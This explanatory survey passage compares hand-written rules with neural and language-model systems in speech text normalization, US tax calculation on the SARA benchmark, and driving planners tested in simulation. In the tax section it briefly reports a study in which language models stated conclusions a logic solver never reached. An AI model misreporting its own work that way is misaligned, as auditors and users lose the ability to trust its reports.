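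Yath (2026), in *Tha*, describes a new system of this kind for Khmer, which people write without spaces between words. Leaving text as it stands adds a weight of 1 per character, while treating a stretch of text as an amount of money adds 0.45 however long it is, so the path with the lowest total weight reads "$1.05" as a single amount. No path can leave a digit as plain text, so the system must speak every digit. Currencies, units and month names are in separate word lists that native speakers can edit. To add a currency, an editor adds an entry to a list, recompiles, which takes 4.7 seconds on a laptop, and tests the result.

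An engineer can make a system read 11/10/2008 as 11 October instead of November 10 by editing the rule that assigns the numbers to day and month, without changing the names of the months. Zhang and colleagues print a short English grammar for reading years. It tries several patterns in turn, such as reading the digits in pairs, and has one extra clause that allows "two thousand ten" as well as "twenty ten". An engineer can tell from the file, before running anything, that deleting this clause would leave only "twenty ten". The file also shows that 2005 would still be read as "two thousand five", because none of the paired patterns fits it and the grammar falls back on the ordinary number.

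Hand-written rules can also change the meaning of the text they normalize. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025) reports that the rule-based normalizer WeText converted "$1,890.125375" to 1,890.1 dollars followed by the separate number 25,375.

### Learning the task from examples

In *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization*, Sproat and Jaitly (2016) challenged other researchers to replace the grammars with a network trained on examples. Such examples hardly exist, because people have no reason to write "six feet" next to "6ft". Sproat and Jaitly, who worked at Google, made them by running 1.1 billion words of English Wikipedia and 290 million words of Russian through Kestrel. They estimated that Kestrel was wrong on about 0.1% of the English tokens (words, punctuation marks and special forms such as dates) and 2.1% of the Russian ones.

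Sproat and Jaitly's better network got 99.7% of the English test tokens right, but its errors included reading "2 mA" (two milliamperes) as "two million liters". Another design, with 99.3% accuracy, turned "60" into "six" and "£900 million" into "nine hundred million euros". They suggest that such errors occur because networks learn that words such as "pounds" and "euros" appear in similar contexts. This helps with most language tasks but makes it easy to substitute one word for the other.

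A score of 99.7% gives little information about such errors. Of the 92,416 test tokens, 85,755 were ordinary words or punctuation marks, which the system only has to copy or skip. A program that did nothing else would score about 93%. Only 36 tokens were amounts of money, so a system that misread every one of them would lose 0.04 percentage points. The score also counts "forty five kilometer" and "thirty five kilometers" as equal errors. In addition, 99.5% of the test tokens had appeared in the training data, and accuracy on the English tokens that had not was 90.6%.

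Sproat and Jaitly then wrote a grammar of about 150 lines to filter the network's readings of money and measurements. In a test with many such expressions, the grammar raised accuracy on measurements from 97.9% to 99.1%. Almost all the remaining measurement errors were in forms that the grammar didn't cover, such as "1/2 cc", so the network's readings of them were not filtered.

### A grammar lists the readings and a network chooses

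Zhang, Sproat and colleagues developed this filter into a general design. A **covering grammar** lists the reasonable readings of a token, and the network chooses the one that suits the sentence. The covering grammar can therefore be much simpler than Kestrel's grammars, which have to produce the one correct reading.

Take the sentence "John lives at 123 King Ave".

1. The system splits the sentence into tokens and gives "123" to the grammar. In the paper's illustration, the grammar returns two readings, "one two three" and "one twenty three".
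2. The network processes the digits together with the words on both sides and ranks candidates for the first word. "One" comes top, and the grammar allows it.
3. For the second word, the network ranks "twenty" above "two". The grammar allows both, so the network's ranking decides.
4. For the third word, the network ranks "two" first, which would send a visitor to number 122. After "one twenty" the grammar allows only "three", so the system discards "two" and takes "three".

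When the grammar has no reading for a token, as with "John", the network's first choice stands.

If the network has already been trained, the grammar should act only after the network has computed its probabilities. Suppose the network gives "one two three" and "one twenty three" a probability of 0.4 each, with a 0.5 chance that the reading ends after "one two three" and a 0.9 chance that it ends after "one twenty three". Multiplying gives 0.20 and 0.36, so "one twenty three" wins. If the program first deletes the continuations the grammar forbids and rescales the rest, the chance of ending becomes 1 for both readings, and they tie at 0.4.

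In this hybrid design, written rules limit the possible outputs and a learned model selects among them, much as some driving systems use rules to reject a learned plan. The design requires output in words. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network trained to go straight from text to sound leaves no obvious place to apply such a grammar, and that engineers could only add more training examples without knowing whether they would help.

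### Fewer errors that change the meaning

Adding the grammar left overall accuracy unchanged at 99.84% on the standard English test and raised it only from 99.17% to 99.22% on a harder test of about a million tokens. The errors changed much more. This table counts the errors on the harder test, excluding tokens that both versions got wrong in the same way.

| Type of token | Errors, network alone | Errors, network with grammar |
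|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 453 | 75 |
| Whole numbers | 49 | 15 |
| Dates | 24 | 4 |
| Money | 18 | 4 |

Of the 75 remaining measurement errors, 74 kept the meaning. The combined system read "45 minutes" as "forty five minute", for example, while the network alone had read it as "forty five millimeters". The exception was "4 kg", which the combined system read as "four grams" because of a fault in the grammar. The network alone made 453 errors, partly because the test data joined numbers and spelled-out units into single tokens far more often than the training data did.

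The team also tested the grammar on 540,000 tokens of hand-corrected text. It changed the outcome for 80 tokens, fixing an unrecoverable error each time. The average error rate fell only from 0.82% to 0.80%, which doesn't show how serious the fixed errors were.

Many of the remaining errors were acceptable readings or annotator mistakes. Excluding these, the combined system was wrong on 0.28% of tokens, compared with an estimated 0.67% for Kestrel. But it still read the Roman numeral II as "the third", and in rare cases the networks replaced a word with an unrelated one, such as "but" with "Sunday". Kestrel never made errors of that kind.

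An auditor can list every permitted reading of a token that the grammar covers. They can also easily test a rule edit by deleting "one two three" from the grammar and checking that the system never produces it for 123. But the grammar doesn't show why the network chose one permitted reading over another, because that choice depends on the network's weights. For 10000, the grammar allowed both "ten thousand" and a digit-by-digit reading, and the network chose the digits. Engineers can correct a case like this without retraining by adding the token to a list of forced readings.

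### What a new language costs

A program can learn much of a covering grammar. For number names, it needs the basic number words and about 300 examples. The French for 97 is *quatre-vingt-dix-sept*, literally "four twenty ten seven". The program tries sums and products of these numbers, finds that 4 × 20 + 10 + 7 gives 97, and extracts a general pattern. People still have to supply month names, units and any special way of reading years. *Proteno* (2021) argues that even this language-specific work makes the method hard to adapt to a new language.

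Labelling training data for the network takes far longer. One of the 2016 researchers labelled 1,000 English tokens in about seven minutes. At that speed, one person would need nearly 1,200 hours to label the 10 million tokens used in the later English experiments.

### Language models take on the task

A large language model needs only instructions and a few examples to do this task. In *A Chat About Boring Problems*, Zhang, Bartley and colleagues (2023) gave 28 example sentences to GPT-4 and tested it on 7,551 others. GPT-4 made 108 errors and Kestrel made 174, but nine of GPT-4's errors were unrecoverable, compared with one of Kestrel's. GPT-4 read the catalogue number "cd 004913" as 404913, while Kestrel read "9/11" as "nine elevenths". The team considered many of the nine minor and expected that a few constraints on the output would remove them.

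*PolyNorm* (Wong, Alshehri and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the rule-based normalizer in Apple's Siri in eight languages, with 20 examples in each of 27 categories. GPT-4o had the lower overall error rate in every language. In American English it got 4.3% of words wrong and the rules got 9.8% wrong, although Apple had not tuned the rules for this test. The rules were more accurate in some categories, such as Mexican Spanish sports scores, where they made no errors and GPT-4o got 11.6% of words wrong.

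Developers change how PolyNorm reads something by revising the examples in its prompt. This is much quicker than writing rules, which Wong and colleagues say often takes months per language, but the effects are harder to confine. Their last revision lowered the overall error rate in all eight languages, yet the rate for Mexican Spanish sports scores rose from 6.3% to 11.6%, and the rate for Mandarin musical notation rose from 4.2% to 7.0%. Each category has 20 examples, so a few words can change these rates considerably. The rates also don't distinguish unrecoverable errors from harmless ones.

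Sproat repeated the challenge in 2022, asking for a purely neural system with no unrecoverable errors. Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, report that at least one model has practically solved reading numbers. They invented six languages, so that no model could have seen the answers, and gave two Anthropic models a few dozen example numbers in each. The models had to name 500 other numbers below a million. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did poorly. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, made no errors in four of the languages and appeared to make some in the other two.

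Those apparent errors came from a bug in the hand-written grammar that produced the reference answers. In these two languages, "one" was supposed to come before "thousand" and every other multiplier after it. The grammar instead put any multiplier that began with the digit 1, such as 163, before "thousand", whereas the model had inferred the intended rule.

In one version of the test, the models wrote a program for the number names and then ran it. This could reduce the work of writing grammars for new languages, because a model would write the rules.

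The experiment doesn't cover money, dates or choosing a reading from context. It is also too small to rule out rare errors. Even with a perfect score on all 3,000 answers across the six languages, the true error rate could be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

### Errors in current speech products

The best language models make few of the number-reading errors that justified the rules, but many speech products still make them. *CN-NewsTTS Bench* (Luo, 2026) tested seven commercial products on Chinese news sentences. The best read 87.9% of the test expressions correctly, and four scored below 60%. Four products got none of the 224 sports scores right, mostly because they read a result such as 96-91 as a range from 96 to 91. Luo scored the recordings with speech recognizers and counted unclear cases as failures, so the true figures may be higher. The test doesn't show whether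 a product's errors come from rules or from a network. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) compared six speech models on numbers, money, codes and formulas, and the best read 65.7% of the English cases correctly.

Speed is one reason products don't simply add a large model. A voice assistant has to start speaking before it finishes composing its reply. *Ready to Speak* (2026) found that normalizing a small model's replies with PolyNorm doubled the computing time. In *StreamTN*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe existing normalizers as largely rule-based. They fine-tuned a model with only 0.6 billion weights to start normalizing after the first few words. The model is fast, but the way it reads numbers and dates is encoded in its weights, so changing it generally means retraining.

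Other developers give part of the work to a language model. The speech company Rime lists patterns that its normalizer misreads, such as dates without a year, and gives customers a system prompt that tells their chatbot to write "April 21st" instead of 04/21. To prepare test recordings, *CoSE-E* (2026) used a fixed script to spell out phone numbers and any other run of four or more digits, then a language model to handle abbreviations, symbols and units. Because the script runs first, it can't catch a number that the model later changes, as a covering grammar could.

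## Tax law: a language model that fills in facts and a program that applies the statute

Tax law suits a comparison of the two designs because its rules are written and public, and applying them to a person's circumstances usually gives one correct amount. Governments also change the rules often. For example, Bloomberg Law's *France MOF Announces Individual Income Tax Filing Deadlines, Information for 2025 Returns* (2026) reports that France raised its income tax brackets by 0.9% for 2025 income.

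Much of the research uses SARA, a dataset introduced in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020). It contains nine sections of the US tax code, simplified by leaving out details such as the rules on employing sailors, and 376 short cases about invented people. Of these cases, 276 come with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a subsection applies to Alice, and 100 come with a question about how much tax someone owes.

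They also translated the statute and every case by hand into Prolog, a programming language in which people write facts and if-then rules and a solver works out what follows. The Prolog version answers all the cases correctly. Neural networks from 2020, trained to answer from the text, got 47% to 55% of the yes-or-no questions right, about the same as guessing. Removing the statute from their input made almost no difference, so they evidently weren't using it.

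### One tax bill, worked out both ways

In one SARA case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017 and her spouse Bob earned nothing. They married in February of that year and file separate returns. Alice's tax takes two steps:

1. She subtracts a standard deduction of $3,000 and two exemptions of $2,000, one for herself and one for Bob, which leaves $32,212. She can claim Bob's exemption only because he has no income and they don't file jointly.
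2. On that amount, a married person filing separately owes $2,767.50 plus 28% of everything above $18,450. That comes to $6,620.86, or $6,621.

SARA uses the dollar amounts printed in the statute and ignores inflation adjustments, so a real taxpayer's bill would differ.

In the direct design, a language model receives the text of all nine sections, the description of the case and the question, and returns a number. One network reads the law, picks out the facts and does the arithmetic, but the system is not purely end-to-end because the statute is separate text that people can edit.

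In the pipeline, the language model only translates the description into facts, starting with the marriage, labelled `m1` here:

```
marriage_(m1).
agent_(m1, alice).
agent_(m1, bob).
start_(m1, "2017-02-03").
```

Similar lines record Alice's pay and the separate returns. These facts are the interface between the language model and the solver. The question becomes `tax(alice, 2017, Amount)`, and the solver applies the hand-written statute to find `Amount`.

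### Raising a threshold

A simplified version of the rule in the second step looks like this, where `:-` means "if":

```
tax_separate(Income, Tax) :-
    Income > 18450, Income =< 44575,
    Tax is 2767.50 + 0.28 * (Income - 18450).
```

Suppose Congress raises the point at which the 28% rate begins from $18,450 to $20,000. Alice now owes 15% of the first $20,000 and 28% of the remaining $12,212, a total of $6,419.36. To make the change, a programmer replaces 18450 with 20000 in this rule and in the neighbouring rule for the 15% rate. The programmer also has to change the fixed sum of $2,767.50, which is 15% of the old threshold, to $3,000. Otherwise the program will undercharge Alice by $232.50. The solver can then recalculate every case from its saved facts without using the language model again.

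In the direct design, someone edits the same figures in the text of the statute, which is just as quick. The model then has to work through every case again, and it may still use a figure it learned in training instead of the new one. If a developer had trained a model to give tax answers without the statute in its prompt, they would have to relabel cases and retrain the model to change the threshold.

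A program that misses an update to the law can compute the wrong tax. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, tested 2,000 synthetic US returns and found that applying the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of them.

### Accuracy, refusals and the cost of errors

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) compared three ways of answering SARA's 100 questions about amounts. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it read the statute and wrote a complete Prolog program, with both the rules and the facts. In the third, it wrote only the facts, and the solver applied a hand-written Prolog version of the statute to them. In this third method, the model also saw the five most similar other cases with their correct Prolog translations.

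An answer counted as right only if it matched the true tax to the nearest dollar. If a program crashed, ran for more than 10 seconds or returned something other than a number, the result counted as a refusal to answer. The team also tried accepting an answer only when two separate attempts agreed.

To compare mistakes with refusals, they estimated what a company would have to charge per return if it paid for its system's errors:

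- If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the full amount of the overstatement.
- If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the true amount, whichever is larger, the cost is 20% of the shortfall, which is the US penalty.
- A smaller understatement costs nothing.
- A refusal costs $270, the average amount an American spends on filing.

The average over all the cases is the break-even price.

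| Model and method | Right | Wrong | Refused | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, direct | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
| GPT-4.1, writes rules and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 | $229 |
| GPT-4.1, writes facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| GPT-4.1, writes facts only, two attempts agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40 |
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3, writes rules and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| o3, writes facts only | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60 |
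| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5, writes rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5, writes facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

Here the split raised accuracy. All three models did better when a hand-written program applied the statute than they did alone, and GPT-4.1 went from 48 right answers to 87. One reason is that SARA's interface leaves out very little, because its designers chose its 61 types of fact to match the facts the statute uses, much as the radiologists' concepts matched the arthritis grade.

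The comparison somewhat favors the third method, which had a correct statute program and worked examples that people had prepared. Without that help, GPT-5 got fewer answers right by writing Prolog than by answering directly. Writing Prolog was still cheaper, because many of the failures were programs that didn't run, which count as refusals, and a refusal costs less than a large mistake.

The prices are less reliable than the counts. Five refusals account for $13.50 of GPT-5's lowest price of about $16 per case, so its nine wrong answers cost only about $228 in total. Some of those answers may be small understatements of tax, to which the formula assigns no cost even though the taxpayer still owes the money. A few large errors can also dominate an average over 100 cases. GPT-4.1's price of $248 has a margin of error of $342.

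### Has direct answering caught up?

On SARA's questions about amounts, newer models that answer directly have nearly caught up with models that translate the facts for a program that applies the statute. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and the hand-written statute. On these questions, GPT-4o got 10% right directly and 82% as a translator, GPT-5.1 got 82% and 83%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 81% and 88%. On the yes-or-no questions, all twelve models did better by answering directly. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, with 95% directly and 87% as a translator.

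*Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested only direct answering, on 91 SARA cases. GPT-5 mini came within 1% of the correct amount in 88% of cases and Qwen3.7-Plus in 90%. GPT-5.2 did so in only 7%, apparently because the test allowed it to return only a single number, without reasoning first. In the study by Kordjamshidi and colleagues, which allowed reasoning, GPT-5.2 got 73% of cases exactly right.

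Both methods still fail on most of the harder cases. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 35 difficult SARA questions about amounts, without supplying a coded statute. The best result was 44%, from o3 writing its own Prolog. GPT-5.1 also did better writing Prolog (44%) than answering directly (16%), but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse with Prolog (22%) than directly (41%). With so few cases, each figure could be off by about 15 percentage points. Developers have since replaced most of these models with stronger ones, so accuracy may already be higher.

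SARA has been public since 2020, so some of the improvement may come from models having memorized its cases. Kordjamshidi and colleagues asked models to pick the original wording of a SARA case from among close paraphrases. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90% and GPT-4o about 25%.

The team therefore ran what was in effect a rule-edit test, changing numbers in both the English text and the Prolog version of the statute and recalculating the answers. On yes-or-no questions that involve amounts, the average accuracy of direct answering fell from 93% to 83%, while the pipeline stayed at about 94%. On questions that ask for an amount, accuracy changed little for either design, falling from 58% to 56% for direct answering and from 83% to 80% for the pipeline. When the team also changed the numbers in the cases, direct answering fell to 50% and the pipeline stayed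 at 80%.

So the models mostly follow an edited statute, but less reliably than a solver does. The pipeline had an advantage in this test because the team produced the correct answers by running the same Prolog statute that the pipeline used, so only a mistranslated case could make it wrong. Even so, one translator, o4-mini, fell from 85% to 69% when only the statute changed. The paper doesn't explain this drop. Some of the facts it filled in may already have been wrong but affected the answer only under the new thresholds, as with the camper that the camera gate mistook for a van.

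### Wrong facts, correctly processed

Suppose the language model wrongly records that Alice and Bob file jointly. The solver raises no error, applies the rules for joint returns and reports a tax of $4,382, which is $2,239 too low. The only mistake in the trace is the filing status it started from. The cost formula would assign no cost to this mistake, because the shortfall is under $5,000.

Holzenberger and colleagues warned in 2020 that small mistakes in a logic program can be catastrophic, and such mistakes are common. Dou and colleagues examined hard questions about amounts that three leading models got wrong on every attempt. When the models wrote Prolog without examples to follow, 52% of the errors were wrong facts, such as the filing status or who depends on whom, 35% were wrong rules, and the rest were numerical. When Jurayj and colleagues tested GPT-5 with the hand-written statute,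 it gave nine wrong answers. The statute was correct, so these errors must have come from GPT-5's translations.

Requiring two attempts to agree catches some of these errors. For GPT-4.1, it cut the number from eight to five but added nine refusals. It can't catch a misreading that the model makes in both attempts.

Contradictory information needs a different check. Sadowski and Chudziak inserted a sentence into Alice's case so that it said the couple filed both jointly and separately. GPT-5 mini, answering directly, returned $6,621 without mentioning the contradiction. Across 108 contradictory cases, the four most accurate models gave the answer to the original case 63% to 76% of the time. But when asked only to check whether the facts were consistent, the same models noticed 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Using this check to block answers lowered accuracy on ordinary cases by at most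 about 5 percentage points. In a pipeline, a programmer could write a rule that stops the calculation if a couple has two filing statuses in one year, but it would work only if the translator had recorded both.

Jurayj and colleagues argue that the pipeline is easier to audit because the program is guaranteed to have produced the answer, whereas a model's written reasoning may not be how it reached its result. An auditor can read the list of facts, compare it with the taxpayer's documents and run the program again. But the guarantee holds only if the solver ran. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic and then report what a solver would conclude. All five sometimes reported conclusions that the solver did not reach, without having carried out the logic. An auditor therefore needs the solver's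 own output rather than a language model's report of it.

### Who writes the statute program?

Lawyers and programmers have to translate the statute before a solver can apply it, and SARA covers only nine simplified sections. The French tax administration, though, calculates a whole income tax with written rules, using a program in a special-purpose language that dates from 1990. But such rules are easy to edit only if people can still understand the code, and *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes the French program as harder and harder to maintain, with workarounds for recent changes in the law.

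Tax laws are awkward to program because they usually state a general rule and then list exceptions, sometimes in a distant section. In most programming languages, adding an exception means rewriting the general rule or adding conditions to it, so the code for one article of law can end up scattered across the program. *Catala* (2021) introduced a language that lets a programmer write the general rule and then attach each exception where the law states it. The exception takes priority when it applies. According to the documentation in OCaml's *package catala*, programmers annotate each line of the legislative text with its meaning in code, so when legislators amend a paragraph, the code to review is next to it.

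In the Panthéon-Sorbonne AI Observatory's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project*, the project's members say they began in response to failures in the programs that calculate French income tax and benefits, which had no verification system. Lawyers and computer scientists write Catala programs together. In *Experience report*, Merigoux describes using the language to rebuild the housing-benefit calculations of CRISTAL, a system already in use at the French family benefits agency. Bae recounts that coding the family benefits in Catala had earlier exposed a rule missing from another program, OpenFisca. This is good evidence that Catala can express complicated law in force, though rebuilding a system is easier than keeping one up to date through years of amendments.

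Some of the checking is automatic. *CUTECat* (2024) describes a tool that generates test cases by exploring the paths through a Catala program. It produced hundreds of thousands of distinct cases for French and US law in under seven hours of computing time. People still have to decide the right answer for each one.

Language models may come to write much of the code. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid, although valid code can still state the wrong rule. In *Law And Order* (2026), a model turns US tax forms and instructions into a program, runs it on returns that free tax software has already worked out, and uses the failures to find and fix mistakes. On separate test returns, the best model's programs scored 100%, while the weakest model's scored 0% on the strictest measure. Developers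 can compile a company's policies for AI agents into code in a similar way. The method needs a trustworthy set of worked answers, which tax authorities and software makers have for existing law but which don't yet exist for a newly passed one.

### Contested readings and vague terms

A statute program also commits everyone to one reading of the law. Tests can't reveal a misreading if the same person wrote the program and the expected answers. To avoid this problem, Bae coded the Korean rule on which firms count as small or medium-sized and compared the program's results with 10,901 statements from listed companies' annual reports. The results matched 89% of the statements.

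After the size limits changed, one clause let some firms keep their status until March 2018. It is unclear whether a firm still too big after that date was entitled to a further three-year grace period. Bae's program assumed it was not. The two readings gave different results in 189 cases, and the firms' statements supported Bae's reading in 130 of them and the other reading in 59. The statements are the firms' own, so they don't settle what the law means.

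A language model that answers directly also has to choose a reading, and it may choose differently for two similar firms without leaving any record. In a program, a lawyer can find and dispute the line that contains the choice, and Bae could count how many cases depended on it. Writing the code can also reveal hidden choices. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, by Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, examines unnoticed choices that programmers had made in the French housing-benefit system.

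Some legal terms are too vague to code as definite rules. German hospitals must perform certain procedures a minimum number of times a year, but insurers can block a hospital only if they have "justified substantial doubts" that it will reach the minimum. Bae found that the share of hospital sites below the threshold that kept their entitlement rose from 34% to 64% over the years studied as insurers changed how they applied this standard, a rise that no fixed numerical rule would have predicted.

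SARA mostly avoids the problem by removing ambiguity from the statute and leaving everyday concepts, such as living somewhere, as facts for the translator to supply. A public agency could treat a vague legal term the same way. An official would decide whether the doubts are justified and enter yes or no with a reason, and the program would then apply the statute. An auditor could see who made the judgment and what followed from it, but would have to assess the judgment by reading the reason, as a court would.

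## Driving planners compared in simulation

Researchers compare driving systems by running them in a simulator and scoring how well each one drives. They can't check each decision against a single correct answer, as they could with the amount in a tax case, because a driver who comes up behind a parked van can reasonably wait, slow down or go round it.

Most driving systems divide the work into three tasks. **Perception** turns camera images and other sensor data into a description of the scene, such as the position, size and speed of each nearby car. **Prediction** estimates where those cars will be over the next few seconds. **Planning** chooses a path and a speed for the system's own car. In a neural-plus-rules pipeline, neural networks handle perception and a hand-written planner is the rule layer. The interface between them is usually a list of boxes, one for each object, often with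 a map.

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of what the boxes leave out. At night, headlights reflecting off other objects can reveal a hidden car, but a planner that receives only boxes has no access to the reflections. A ball rolling into a residential street suggests that a child may follow, so the car should slow down, but braking suddenly for a ball on a highway could cause a rear-end collision. To handle both cases, engineers have to add "ball" to the objects the detector reports and write a different rule for each kind of road.

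### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an **open-loop** test, the planner receives a recording of a human drive and proposes a path at each moment. A program measures how far each proposed path is from the one the human took, but the proposals never move the car. In a **closed-loop** test, the planner controls a simulated car and has to deal with the results of its earlier decisions.

The difference matters most for planners that learn by imitating people. In the recordings, the car is almost always near the middle of its lane, because the human driver kept it there. A planner that drifts half a metre towards the kerb is in a situation its training data barely covers, so it may drift further. An open-loop test can't reveal this, because it returns the car to its recorded position at every step.

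Much of the research uses nuPlan, a benchmark that Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards learning-based planning*. Its scenarios come from 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The planner receives accurate object positions and a detailed map, so nuPlan tests planning without the mistakes of a real perception system. In the non-reactive version of the closed-loop test, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. In the reactive version, the other cars respond to the planner's car using a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model.

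The closed-loop score for a scenario starts as a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), obeying the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). A car that covers 80% of the expected distance and brakes too sharply for comfort, but otherwise drives perfectly, gets (5 + 4 + 4 + 0) ÷ 16, or about 81 out of 100. The program then multiplies this average by penalty factors for serious failures, such as leaving the road. The factor for causing a collision with another vehicle is 0, which makes the whole score 0.

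### The Intelligent Driver Model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing set out the formula in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000), which simulates jams on German freeways. It computes a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car in front, and Δv, the amount by which it is going faster than that car:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

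where s* is the desired gap:

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv ÷ (2√(ab))

| Symbol | Meaning | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 120 km/h |
| T | Time gap to the car in front | 1.6 s |
| s₀ | Gap in stationary traffic | 2 m |
| a | Maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² |
| b | Comfortable braking | 1.67 m/s² |
| δ | How late the acceleration tails off as the car nears v₀ | 4 |

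On an empty road, only the first two terms in the brackets matter, and the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. The third term makes the car brake when the actual gap falls too far below the desired one. The last part of s* makes the car brake early when it is catching up with the car ahead. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), closing in at 5 m/s adds about 45 metres to the desired gap.

A safety manager who wants the car to keep further back can raise T from 1.5 to 2 seconds with one edit and no retraining. At 20 m/s behind a car going at the same speed, the desired gap rises from 2 + 20 × 1.5 = 32 metres to 2 + 20 × 2 = 42 metres. The manager can also use the formula to predict how the car will respond. Before the change, it had settled about 34 metres behind the car in front, slightly more than the original desired gap. It now brakes gently, at about 0.46 m/s², and drops back to 45 metres.

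The edit also reduces traffic flow, which the manager might not expect. If every car is 5 metres long and adopts the new setting, a lane moving at 20 m/s carries about 1,440 cars an hour instead of 1,830. Treiber and colleagues created the bottlenecks in their simulations by raising T on one stretch of road.

### Rules against learned planners on nuPlan

By 2023, the formula was more than twenty years old, and most work on learned planners no longer compared them with rule-based ones. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested the formula and PDM-Closed, the team's own more elaborate rule-based planner, on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios of 14 types.

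| Planner | Closed loop, reactive traffic | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (rules) | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 50 | 86 |

The rule-based planners ranked first in closed-loop tests and last in open-loop tests. In an open-loop test, a planner loses points for choosing a different lane from the human, even if it would have driven safely there. PDM-Open, the open-loop winner, is a small network that receives only the centre line of its route and the car's own recent motion. It has no information about other cars, so its high score is good evidence that open-loop tests don't measure driving ability.

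In the same study, lowering the formula's maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s² raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but cut its score in reactive traffic from 77 to 54, so a developer who relied on the open-loop score would have kept this change to the rule.

PDM-Closed extends the formula by trying several versions of it many times a second:

1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and takes their centre line.
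2. It predicts that every other road user will continue at the same speed in the same direction.
3. It uses the formula to generate 15 candidate paths, each four seconds long. They combine five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions: on the centre line, 1 metre to the left and 1 metre to the right.
4. It simulates how the car would actually move along each path.
5. It scores each result for traffic rules, progress and comfort.
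6. It follows the path with the highest score. If even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard instead.

The planner's score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 89 without the sideways positions, to 88 without the range of speeds, and to 86 without the predictions. An auditor can list the 15 candidates at any moment and see from their scores why the planner chose the one it did.

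A version with a small network added won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which also counted open-loop scores. The network raised the open-loop score to 84 without changing how the car drove, because it adjusted only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. When Dauner and colleagues let the network adjust the whole path, the score in reactive traffic dropped from 92 to 58.

These results have clear limits. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, and its scoring rules closely resemble nuPlan's own, so it comes close to choosing paths by the same measures used to grade it. nuPlan also gives every planner the same accurate objects and map, so the results compare hand-written rules with learned planners that aren't fully end-to-end.

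### Sixteen textbook planners inside an end-to-end model

Look (2026) tested hand-written planners on the imperfect perception of UniAD, an end-to-end driving model from 2023, in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, published in November. UniAD tracks objects, maps the road and forecasts movement, and a learned planner then chooses a path. Look kept the trained weights frozen and replaced only the planner, which turned UniAD into a neural-plus-rules pipeline.

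The new planners used the objects, forecasts and road areas that UniAD outputs, and had no detailed map. They sent six points, spaced half a second apart, to the same controller that UniAD's planner uses. Any difference in driving therefore comes from the planner.

Each planner combines one of four ways to find a path with one of four ways to decide how to move along it. The simplest path is a reference line that follows the road and ignores obstacles. A* finds the route with the lowest total penalty across a grid of half-metre squares, and hybrid A* does the same using only curves that a car can drive. RRT* builds a path by growing a tree of random points. To plan the movement, a lattice planner generates many candidate trajectories and selects the collision-free one with the lowest penalty. An optimizer adjusts the steering and acceleration over the next three seconds to reduce a penalty.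 The s–t search keeps the path fixed and chooses only the speed. The dynamic window method compares the arcs that the car could drive at the speeds and turning rates it can reach.

The tests ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that generates camera images from reconstructions of real drives and inserts extra cars into most of them. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average mark for safety and comfort. Over 436 scenarios, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. The sixteen replacements scored as follows:

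| Path | Lattice | Optimizer | s–t search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A* | 35.1 | 41.8 | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Nine of the sixteen hand-written planners beat UniAD's planner. Six of those gains and two of the seven losses were more than twice the standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The average score of all sixteen is 33.5, so writing the planner by hand brought little benefit in itself. The two planners that scored above 40 both give the optimizer a path that a car can drive.

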